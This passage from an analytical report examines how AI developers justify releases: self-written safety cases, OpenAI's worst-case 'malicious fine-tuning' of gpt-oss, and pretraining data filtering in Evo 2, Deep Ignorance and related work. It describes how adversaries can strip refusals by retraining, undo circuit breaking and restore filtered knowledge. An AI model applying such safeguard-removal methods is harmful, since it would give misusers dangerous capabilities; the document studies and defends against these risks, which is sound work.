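The number of attempts is as hard to know here as in the earlier illustration, because attempts are rare and secret. Past figures may also stop applying once an assistant makes the work easier.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, had this problem with a similar model. For cyberattacks, they started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but they had to supply their own illustrative values for attack volumes, chances of success and the effect of different forms of release. For biology, they judged the evidence too limited to support any number. This uncertainty matters because a threefold change in one guess reversed the decision in the table above.

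One reply is to choose pessimistic values throughout. If the risk still comes out below T, the exact numbers matter less. But Clymer and colleagues warn that overly pessimistic estimates "risk 'crying wolf'" and burden developers for no benefit. Another is to use comparisons in which the unknown numbers cancel out. In the invented example, the safeguards remove three-quarters of the harm that the assistant would otherwise add, whether there are 10 attempts a year or 1,000. Such comparisons can help developers choose between two sets of safeguards, but they cannot show that the remaining quarter of the harm is acceptable.

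The worked example decides a release by comparing a risk estimate with a fixed limit, which Schuett and colleagues had advised against in their comments to NIST. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and urge caution about conclusions that depend on its details, but they still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Using one at least makes a developer write down its guess about attempts, which would go unstated in a decision based on general impressions. A sensible compromise would be to use the model to find which assumptions the release depends on, and to distrust any case that relies on a precise value for one of them.

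### A case that the developer writes itself

The developer picks the threshold, the experts and the red team, and it earns money if the case succeeds. It could settle every doubtful point in favour of release and still produce a document that looks rigorous.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should write the safety case because they should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and because they have the most information about them. The usual remedy for the conflict of interest is independent review. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence and criticise the final argument, and it sees value in publishing a redacted version. A safety case puts the evidence for each claim next to it, so reviewers can challenge a particular step.

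How much a review adds depends on what the reviewers are allowed to do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, outside assessors who use their own methods can test whether a developer's conclusions hold under a different approach. Assessors who mainly lend the developer extra staff or expertise do less of this testing. Reviewers can repeat the measurement of E(r), but even good ones know no more than the developer about how many people will attempt misuse.

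Some of the weakest evidence in the worked example concerns the developer itself. The example mostly cites the developer's own stated procedures to support the claims that it will respond within a month and keep its safeguards in place. Stated procedures are poor evidence that a company will restrict a profitable product at short notice. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release, and a reviewer could ask for the records of these drills. The UK AI Security Institute says a full safety case would also need arguments about the organisation, for example that it has an appropriate safety culture and properly trained staff. The institute adds that nobody yet knows the best way to write safety cases for frontier AI.

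### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI's guidelines calling for safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs cover only that kind of training, not the internal or external deployment of models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They mainly concern models that act against their developers' intentions, whereas Clymer and colleagues' case concerns malicious users.

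The guidelines partly address the problem of the developer judging its own work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case, which would count in their performance reviews. A veto is stronger than the advisory role of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but everyone who holds one works for the company. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

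In the September guidelines, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that it was building towards. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI models as they are for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity". Evidence about one model may therefore not carry over to its successor. In the worked example, the developer would have to re-estimate the inputs that depend on the model, such as p_pre(t) and E(r), for each new model. It would still have to guess the number of attempts, however well it understood the model.

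## gpt-oss in 2025: testing the worst version before publishing the weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone run and modify them. The company's safety tests focused on the larger one (here called gpt-oss), which has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company cannot add safeguards or revoke access once the weights are public. The safety case in the previous section depended on the developer being able to repair its safeguards within a month, but OpenAI had to decide whether to release gpt-oss based on what the model could do for someone who had already removed its safeguards.

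### What refusal rates leave out

Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that these figures describe only the version the developer released. gpt-oss did well by this measure, giving safe answers 98% to 99% of the time when OpenAI tried known jailbreaks on it, about the same as o4-mini, one of the company's hosted models.

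On one biology test, the released model's score revealed little about the risk of publishing its weights. The test, Gryphon Free Response, consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI estimates that human experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained the refusals away, with little loss of ability, and gave the model further training in biology. That version scored higher than the experts. The 0% accurately measured the safeguard, which an adversary who downloads the model can remove.

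Wallace and colleagues' alternative, which they call "malicious fine-tuning", was to train gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as they could, then test the result. They kept the altered versions private. One version specialised in biology and another in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

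An ordinary safeguards-off evaluation measures the abilities a model already has. Malicious fine-tuning also measures abilities an adversary could add, which matter much more when the adversary has the weights.

### The assumed adversary

The adversary in these tests has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They can give gpt-oss substantial further training but could not build a similar model from scratch. The tests exclude anyone who could, because such an adversary would gain little from the release. Shevlane and Dafoe used the term "Goldilocks zone" for the position of people who can use the work but could not produce it themselves.

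OpenAI used its own training methods, which it considers the best in the field, so in that respect the test was probably harsher than a real attack. But the upper limit on the adversary is somewhat unclear. Training gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $4.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. That is also a seven-figure sum, so the difference between this adversary and one who could train such a model must be mostly expertise, data and the cost of failed attempts.

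The test does not cover anyone with greater resources. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes its own version. Even if the start-up meant no harm, it could give others a more dangerous model than the one OpenAI tested.

### Biology: close to o3, short of the experts on protocols

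Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, a more capable hosted model from OpenAI. They used a version of o3 that no longer refused requests, to estimate the most an adversary could get from the hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless ones. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High.

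| Test | Subject | Expert baseline | Result of the further-trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, and within the margin of error of all three open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions whose answers mostly circulate among practitioners | 80% for the experts' most common answer, 63% for a strong individual expert | One point above o3, and about level with Kimi K2 |
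| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, and slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in 52 unpublished protocols that scientists had used themselves | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, but significantly above all three open models |

In the model card, o3 also ranks first on Tacit Knowledge. The two documents differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a version from shortly before training ended, while the card covers the released version.

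SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, supplied four further tests covering knowledge of particular pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and questions that only a few specialists can answer. On average, the further-trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and had people attack the model by hand. According to the model card, SecureBio judged that gpt-oss remained below o3 overall in reliability and depth.

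Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, neither of which requires an adversary to know much biology. OpenAI also trained the model on protocol errors because it was weakest there, but this did not bring it up to the experts' level.

### Cybersecurity: little to gain from further training

One of OpenAI's two kinds of cyber test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI trained the model on the easier challenges and tested it on the professional ones, counting a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. According to the model card, the further-trained gpt-oss scored three percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues found that the training had raised its score only slightly, by less than the margin of error.

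The other tests were five "cyber ranges", emulated networks in which a model has to link several steps into a complete attack. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them unaided. OpenAI had no human baseline but expected that a security professional could complete all five. A model that fails these tests lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself, though doing well on them would not prove that it had reached High.

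Further training helped less in cybersecurity than in biology because the original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access also helped little. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. More security training would not necessarily fix these problems, but better software around the model might, and other people can write that software after the release.

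An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect by fitting this curve to the professional challenges:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α measures how independent repeated attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are fully independent, while a lower value means that later attempts tend to fail for the same reasons as earlier ones. In an invented example where p is 5%, reaching a 75% chance of at least one success takes about 27 attempts if α is 1 and about 730 if α is 0.5.

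For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reached 75% after 367 attempts. Someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed long before then, but as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, someone looking for flaws in a private copy of open-source software could make all 367 attempts unseen. If the attacker were using a hosted model, its developer might at least notice the traffic.

### How the results supported the release

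OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model but were not meant to settle it. The case for release, put together from the two documents, has four steps:

1. OpenAI made gpt-oss as dangerous as it could, and overall the model did not surpass o3.
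2. OpenAI had rated o3 below High.
3. A realistic adversary therefore could not bring gpt-oss up to High.
4. Existing open models were already nearly as capable in biology, so publishing gpt-oss would add little.

In cybersecurity the first three steps are fairly secure, since both models failed every cyber range. In biology the second step leaves little room for error. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold and notes that it exceeded the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High in biology therefore depended heavily on its difficulty finding errors in laboratory protocols.

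OpenAI had also rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution less than three weeks earlier, and its framework treats test results as a lower bound on a model's capability. gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests, so even a modest improvement in technique after the release might take it past o3, and OpenAI could not then withdraw the weights.

The threshold matters more for an open model than for a hosted one, because OpenAI cannot monitor use or ban accounts once the weights are published. A rating just above the threshold would probably have meant not publishing gpt-oss at all, while a rating just below it meant that the framework required no special safeguards.

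Step three also depends on OpenAI's testers having come close to the worst case. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why the tests may have fallen short. The training sets were small, and the cyber set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were simple, and earlier research had found that dividing work among cooperating agents can improve results. An adversary could also teach the model the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data, though halving the biology-related data seemed to have little effect on the model's scores.

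### What outside reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI showed an early draft of the paper and non-public details of its training data to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and answered their questions in a one-hour session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent.

Several of the changes made the test harsher or more reliable. METR asked for more training on material resembling ProtocolQA, since that test was likely to determine whether a model counted as High, and OpenAI added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data. METR also asked for checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI added a protocol test whose answers were not available online, updated its virology test, and reported failures due to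 refusal separately from failures due to lack of ability.

OpenAI rejected three of the urgent recommendations. It declined to rerun every test with a method that picks the best of several answers, because it expected little gain. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. The reviewer objected that the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, and OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap.

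The third rejected proposal was to test closed and open models together. An adversary might put most questions to a stronger hosted model and use an open one only where the hosted model refuses, so an open model that is weaker overall could still supply what was missing. OpenAI answered that its hosted models rarely refuse the harmless stand-ins used in most of these tests, so the measurement would reveal little. That is a fair point about the available tests, but it leaves the threat unexamined, and comparing each model's separate score with o3's does not test for it either.

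METR contributed 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first said it used a "holistic process" to decide. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how far below High gpt-oss was.

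METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its review before publication. METR says OpenAI's changes did not affect its conclusions, though it had to remove a reference to an unpublished draft. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review is good evidence that the experiments improved, but it was not meant to endorse the release.

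### The marginal-risk argument

The fourth step in OpenAI's case relies on an argument already central to the debate over open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for judging open models by their marginal risk. They found the research at the time too thin to establish that risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also thought people disagreed partly because studies had examined different parts of the question under different assumptions.

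Their remedy was a framework with six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Applied to gpt-oss, it shows which parts of the question OpenAI examined:

| Step | OpenAI's published work on gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A skilled adversary with a seven-figure computing budget |
| Assess the existing risk without open models | Mostly through the scores of o3 and human experts |
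| Assess existing defences | Very little |
| Give evidence of the marginal risk | Scores before and after further training, compared with other open models |
| Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against | Very little, beyond a call for society to become more resilient |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | A detailed list of limitations |

The two neglected steps link a test score to harm. Better advice may make little difference to an amateur if suppliers of dangerous materials check their customers well, but even a small improvement might matter if they don't. The abstract of the conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* nevertheless concludes that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. The experiments support the narrower claim that the release added little capability on most of the tests.

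The US government reached a similar position a year before gpt-oss. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied models with published weights, as a 2023 executive order required, and concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the government should not restrict the publication of weights. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes the method as a "marginal risk analysis", which covers the risks specific to open weights and not the risks of AI in general.

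NTIA called for monitoring instead of mandatory restrictions, but kept open the option to restrict access if the evidence changes. The Benton Institute's summary page, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, lists what officials should watch, including how long open models take to match the capabilities of leading closed ones.

NTIA asked how much risk open weights add to the risks AI would pose without them, while OpenAI asked how much risk one more open model adds to that from the open models already in circulation. A capable model could add substantial risk by NTIA's comparison, because publishing its weights lets people remove safeguards that a hosted version would keep, but little by OpenAI's, because somebody else has already published a similar model.

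### The rising baseline and the untuned rivals

OpenAI's comparison resembles the argument that somebody else will publish anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to exclude. It is stronger because the other models were already public, but it has the same problem of a moving baseline as the later stages of the GPT-2 release.

The baseline for comparison changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared the model's biology results mainly with those of DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out. In the model card, OpenAI cites those two models as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. SecureBio had finished its analysis before they came out, so OpenAI made that comparison itself. Once gpt-oss was public, the next developer could add it to the baseline.

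Wallace and colleagues write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually carry open models to High or Critical. OpenAI's High threshold in biology has a fixed baseline, so it could prevent this if OpenAI counts the marginal comparison in favour of a release only when the model is also below that threshold. This rule is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applies it consistently across releases as long as the corresponding test scores are undisclosed.

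Another obvious weakness is that Wallace and colleagues did not have the capacity to give the other open models the same further training and tools. They did test Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently based on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what web access might add. The weakness is less serious than it looks, because further training would probably have raised the rivals' scores and made the contribution of gpt-oss look smaller. If anything, the estimate of marginal risk is too high. But nobody learned how dangerous the rivals could become, and one of them might have been a better choice for an adversary.

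The TroubleshootingBench results are harder to reconcile with the claim that the release added little, because even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rivals. OpenAI designed the test to measure practical knowledge that people gain at the bench and do not find online, which novices lack. A lead on this test may matter more than a tie on several tests of textbook knowledge. Test scores also don't measure how much a model costs to run, how easy it is to retrain or how often it invents facts. An adversary might prefer gpt-oss to another model with the same scores because gpt-oss fits on one processor.

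Supporters of open release can reply that withholding a model that others have nearly matched would prevent little misuse and keep legitimate users from having it. Kapoor and colleagues count innovation, competition, transparency and more widely distributed decision-making power among the benefits of open models. OpenAI points to health care, where gpt-oss came close to o3 on a test of realistic medical conversations. A clinic that cannot afford a hosted service, or is not allowed to send patients' data to one, could run gpt-oss locally. OpenAI did not quantify how these benefits compare with the risks.

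### Open models after gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued, even small open models might reach High. Developers would then need ways to stop people from retraining a model for harmful tasks, and society would need better defences against biological and cyber threats. Since then, closed models have moved well past o3. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off, and they exceeded all the expert scores on its tests of biological knowledge. If open models follow four to eight months behind, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated for 2025, some with similar scores would have been due between August and December 2026. It would then no longer be realistic to expect leading open models to stay below o3. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework addresses this situation with thresholds for open models.

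It is less clear how many other developers have published tests comparable to OpenAI's. Meta's framework describes a comparable test, in which Meta trains a model on the dangerous subject before releasing the weights, but a framework only describes what a company intends to do. To judge a particular open model, outsiders also need its scores after further training, the amount of effort that went into that training, and the names of the baseline models.

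## Evo 2 and filtered training data: leaving the capability out

Anyone with a model's weights can undo its refusal training. Some developers therefore remove dangerous material from the training data instead, so that there is no safeguard to undo. Researchers call this data filtering or data exclusion.

In the formula given at the start, filtering reduces *s1*, the chance of success with an unsafeguarded model, but not *b*, the share of would-be misusers who get past the safeguards. It could therefore still help after an open release, when *b* is close to 100%.

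### A genome model without certain viruses

The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025. The model was trained on DNA much as a language model is trained on text, and biologists use it to predict the effects of mutations and to design new sequences. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, gives the size of the training data as 9 trillion DNA base pairs. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the team shared the weights, the code and the training data, so it kept no control over who uses the model.

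Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms such as animals, plants and fungi whose cells have a nucleus. They did not want an open model to spread the ability to design or alter viruses that cause human disease. They kept the genomes of bacteria-infecting viruses, which may help treat infections. The exclusion covers many viruses that do not cause human disease, such as those that attack only crops. But excluding viruses by host is easier than judging case by case which ones are dangerous.

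The developers then tested whether the exclusion had worked. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did poorly on the excluded kind of virus, and no better than chance on some tasks. The team also tried to get the model to generate proteins from disease-causing viruses. These tests show that the model was weak in this area, but they don't show how much of the weakness came from the exclusion, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

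In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a smaller kind of biological model. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in their training data. Filtering barely affected performance on other proteins. On viral proteins, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. At predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). However, most of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

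Maiwald and colleagues found that further training can restore abilities that filtering removed from biological models, and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports the same finding. Filtering alone is therefore not a durable safeguard for these models.

### Deep Ignorance: the test on language models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They filtered out "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts about pathogens and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless in themselves but resemble more dangerous ones.

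The filter had two stages. A program first checked every document against a list of specialist terms. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group that co-led the work. More than 90% of documents passed this check. A classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as being about the target subject. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training required. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

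On the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, they had the models rate each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. The filtered models scored near chance on this version. Filtering was less effective on the multiple-choice version, where safeguards added after training worked better. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

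The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject. A company that trains an open model on its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, but probably not the effect of filtering.

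The resistance is less impressive in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens amount to about 0.06% of the text each model was originally trained on, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for such an attack would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands, and they expect suitable data to be the main obstacle. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one might require rarer expertise. But that obstacle protects a model only until someone shares the data or publishes a retrained copy.

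Filtering also failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading a particular scientific abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking made models answer badly even then, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood further training combined with information supplied in the prompt.

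O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for a short factual answer, but less convincing for a technical paper that a novice could not follow without the model's explanation. A developer that hosts its model could even make use of this weakness of filtering by training the model without the sensitive material and giving only vetted users access to a library that contains it.

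### Half the biology data and no visible gap

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered the training data for hazardous material, especially about biosecurity, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, after training the refusals out of both models. The two had similar scores on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse in biology if the halving had worked, but it did about as well.

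OpenAI concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins", but saw a possible advantage in that an adversary might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. Both conclusions follow if the model had already learned most of what it could from the extra data.

The simplest explanation for the difference from *Deep Ignorance* is how much data the developers removed. A model can learn a fact from any document that mentions it. Suppose ten documents contain a fact and a developer removes each with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are removed is *r*¹⁰, which is about 0.1% when *r* is 50% and about 82% when *r* is 98%. Halving a dataset therefore leaves in nearly every fact that appears more than a few times, while a thorough filter can remove many of them.

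The comparison was also uncontrolled. O'Brien and colleagues' models differed only in their data, but gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products, and other differences between them could have hidden a modest effect. We can't learn much from the comparison about OpenAI's filter for hazardous material either, because OpenAI had reused that filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and the stated difference between gpt-oss and o4-mini was the halving.

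The tests also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked for specific facts, which a model knows only if it learned them in training. OpenAI's biology tests include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and a model that reasons well can find some of them using general knowledge of biology.

Model size could also matter, but it is a weak explanation on its own, because filtering has worked better on larger models in the controlled experiments so far. gpt-oss has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may be better at piecing a subject together from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*).

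An experiment at Anthropic shows how the size of the effect can depend on the model being tested. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure it against the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin over the 25% expected from guessing. That margin was small, so filtering had little harmful knowledge to remove. They found no significant drop in useful abilities, but did not test whether the effect survives further training, which they left for later work.

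### Making the gap harder to close

Several groups have since tried to improve tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard withstands changes to the model's weights. Most use medicine or another harmless subject as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so they could keep the harmless parts of a text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 when they filtered whole documents. It scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It was also about ten times as resistant to retraining as a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after training. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than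 the unfiltered one did, although some earlier work had suggested that a model has to know about a danger to refuse requests about it properly.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. At about 1 billion parameters, an adversary then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make the model predict such text as well as the unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The improvement was 20-fold, up from threefold in their smallest model. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens the model was trained on. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology, though much less so than at medicine.

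O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by adding false biology documents to the training data, but it did not clearly improve on filtering. They suspect that even false documents made their models more familiar with the subject.

Filtering also requires a company to train two models if it wants to offer one with virology to vetted laboratories and one without it to the public. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that needs only one training run. GRAM adds a separate module to the model for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text updates only the virology module. The developer can later delete each module or switch it on for trusted users, so a single model with four modules has 16 possible configurations.

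Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. Deletion also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, so it has the same limits once the weights are public. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any Claude model.

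These improvements are hard to compare because the researchers used different attacks and different definitions of recovery. For example, the gap between DETER's 2.09 million tokens and the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* does not show that the older method is stronger. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this problem across the field and tries to fix it with a common set of nine attacks.

None of these experiments was at frontier scale. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies could afford such research but are "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models. Several say they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had measured the effect. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight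 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed it as unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. A developer that relies on filtering for a frontier model therefore has to test that model, including after further training, and cannot just cite results from small ones.

### A decision made before training

A developer can adjust a classifier after release, but it has to choose a data filter before it knows how capable the model will be. If the filter misses something, the developer may have to retrain the model to fix it. If the filter removes too much data, vaccine researchers lose help from the model that they could otherwise have received through a trusted-access programme.

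*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises the political objection that the same methods let a government or company remove any subject it dislikes, and that filtering a public dataset can affect other models whose developers don't know about it. Users could judge a filter more easily if developers disclosed which subjects they had removed. Publishing the removed documents would be risky, though, because they are what an adversary needs. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

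### Why cyber skill is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents. It seems to work less well on general tendencies such as toxicity. In other researchers' work, models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data.

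A model can learn to find software flaws from ordinary code and bug reports, so the skill does not depend on a small set of documents. It requires following what a program does, noticing where that differs from what the programmer intended, and testing whether the suspected flaw is real. If a developer removed every hacking tutorial from the training data, the model could still work out much of their content from its knowledge of programming. Removing enough code to prevent that would ruin the model as a programming assistant.

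The gpt-oss tests support this view, because the model failed at cyber tasks mostly because it used time and tools poorly. Developers are trying to fix these faults for commercial reasons, and each improvement is likely to make a model better at attacks too. Even in the protein models, where the subject is much easier to separate from the rest of the data, the filtered versions trained on no viral proteins and still got about a third of the improvement on them.

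The GRAM experiments did isolate cybersecurity, along with three other subjects, but they measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether it could find a flaw in a program. A model might predict such text badly and still find flaws. Anthropic itself warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives offensive and defensive cybersecurity as an example. For cyber capabilities, developers therefore still rely mainly on refusals, classifiers and access controls, which protect a hosted model but not one that anyone can download.

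## The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework: release rules for open-weight models at the frontier

In November 2026, the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI proposed rules for deciding whether, when and to whom a developer should release the weights of a highly capable model. Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, develops the open-weight GLM models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. Many of the earlier framework's rules assume that the developer can limit access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it.

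The new rules apply only to open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in a dangerous field. They cover misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. After identifying the risks, a developer sets thresholds, analyses the model, decides on a release, reduces the remaining risk and arranges oversight.

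### Four dimensions and a lower trigger

The thresholds come from the earlier framework, in which "red lines" are unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger measures. Developers consider four dimensions to decide how much extra margin an open model needs. The table applies them to one capability, the ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack.

| Dimension | Closed model | Open-weight model |
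|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment: where the model runs and under what controls | The developer's servers, where it can monitor traffic and close accounts | Any machine, with no monitoring by the developer |
| Threat source: who or what could cause harm | Mainly people who can get an account and defeat the safeguards from outside | Also people who can retrain the model, and anyone who downloads their version |
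| Enabling capability: what the model contributes to an attack | What it does with its refusals and filters working | The most that a well-resourced group could get from it through further training |
| Societal resilience: how well society withstands and recovers from attacks | Software companies repair flaws, perhaps with early access to the model | More defenders can run and adapt the model, but attackers can too |

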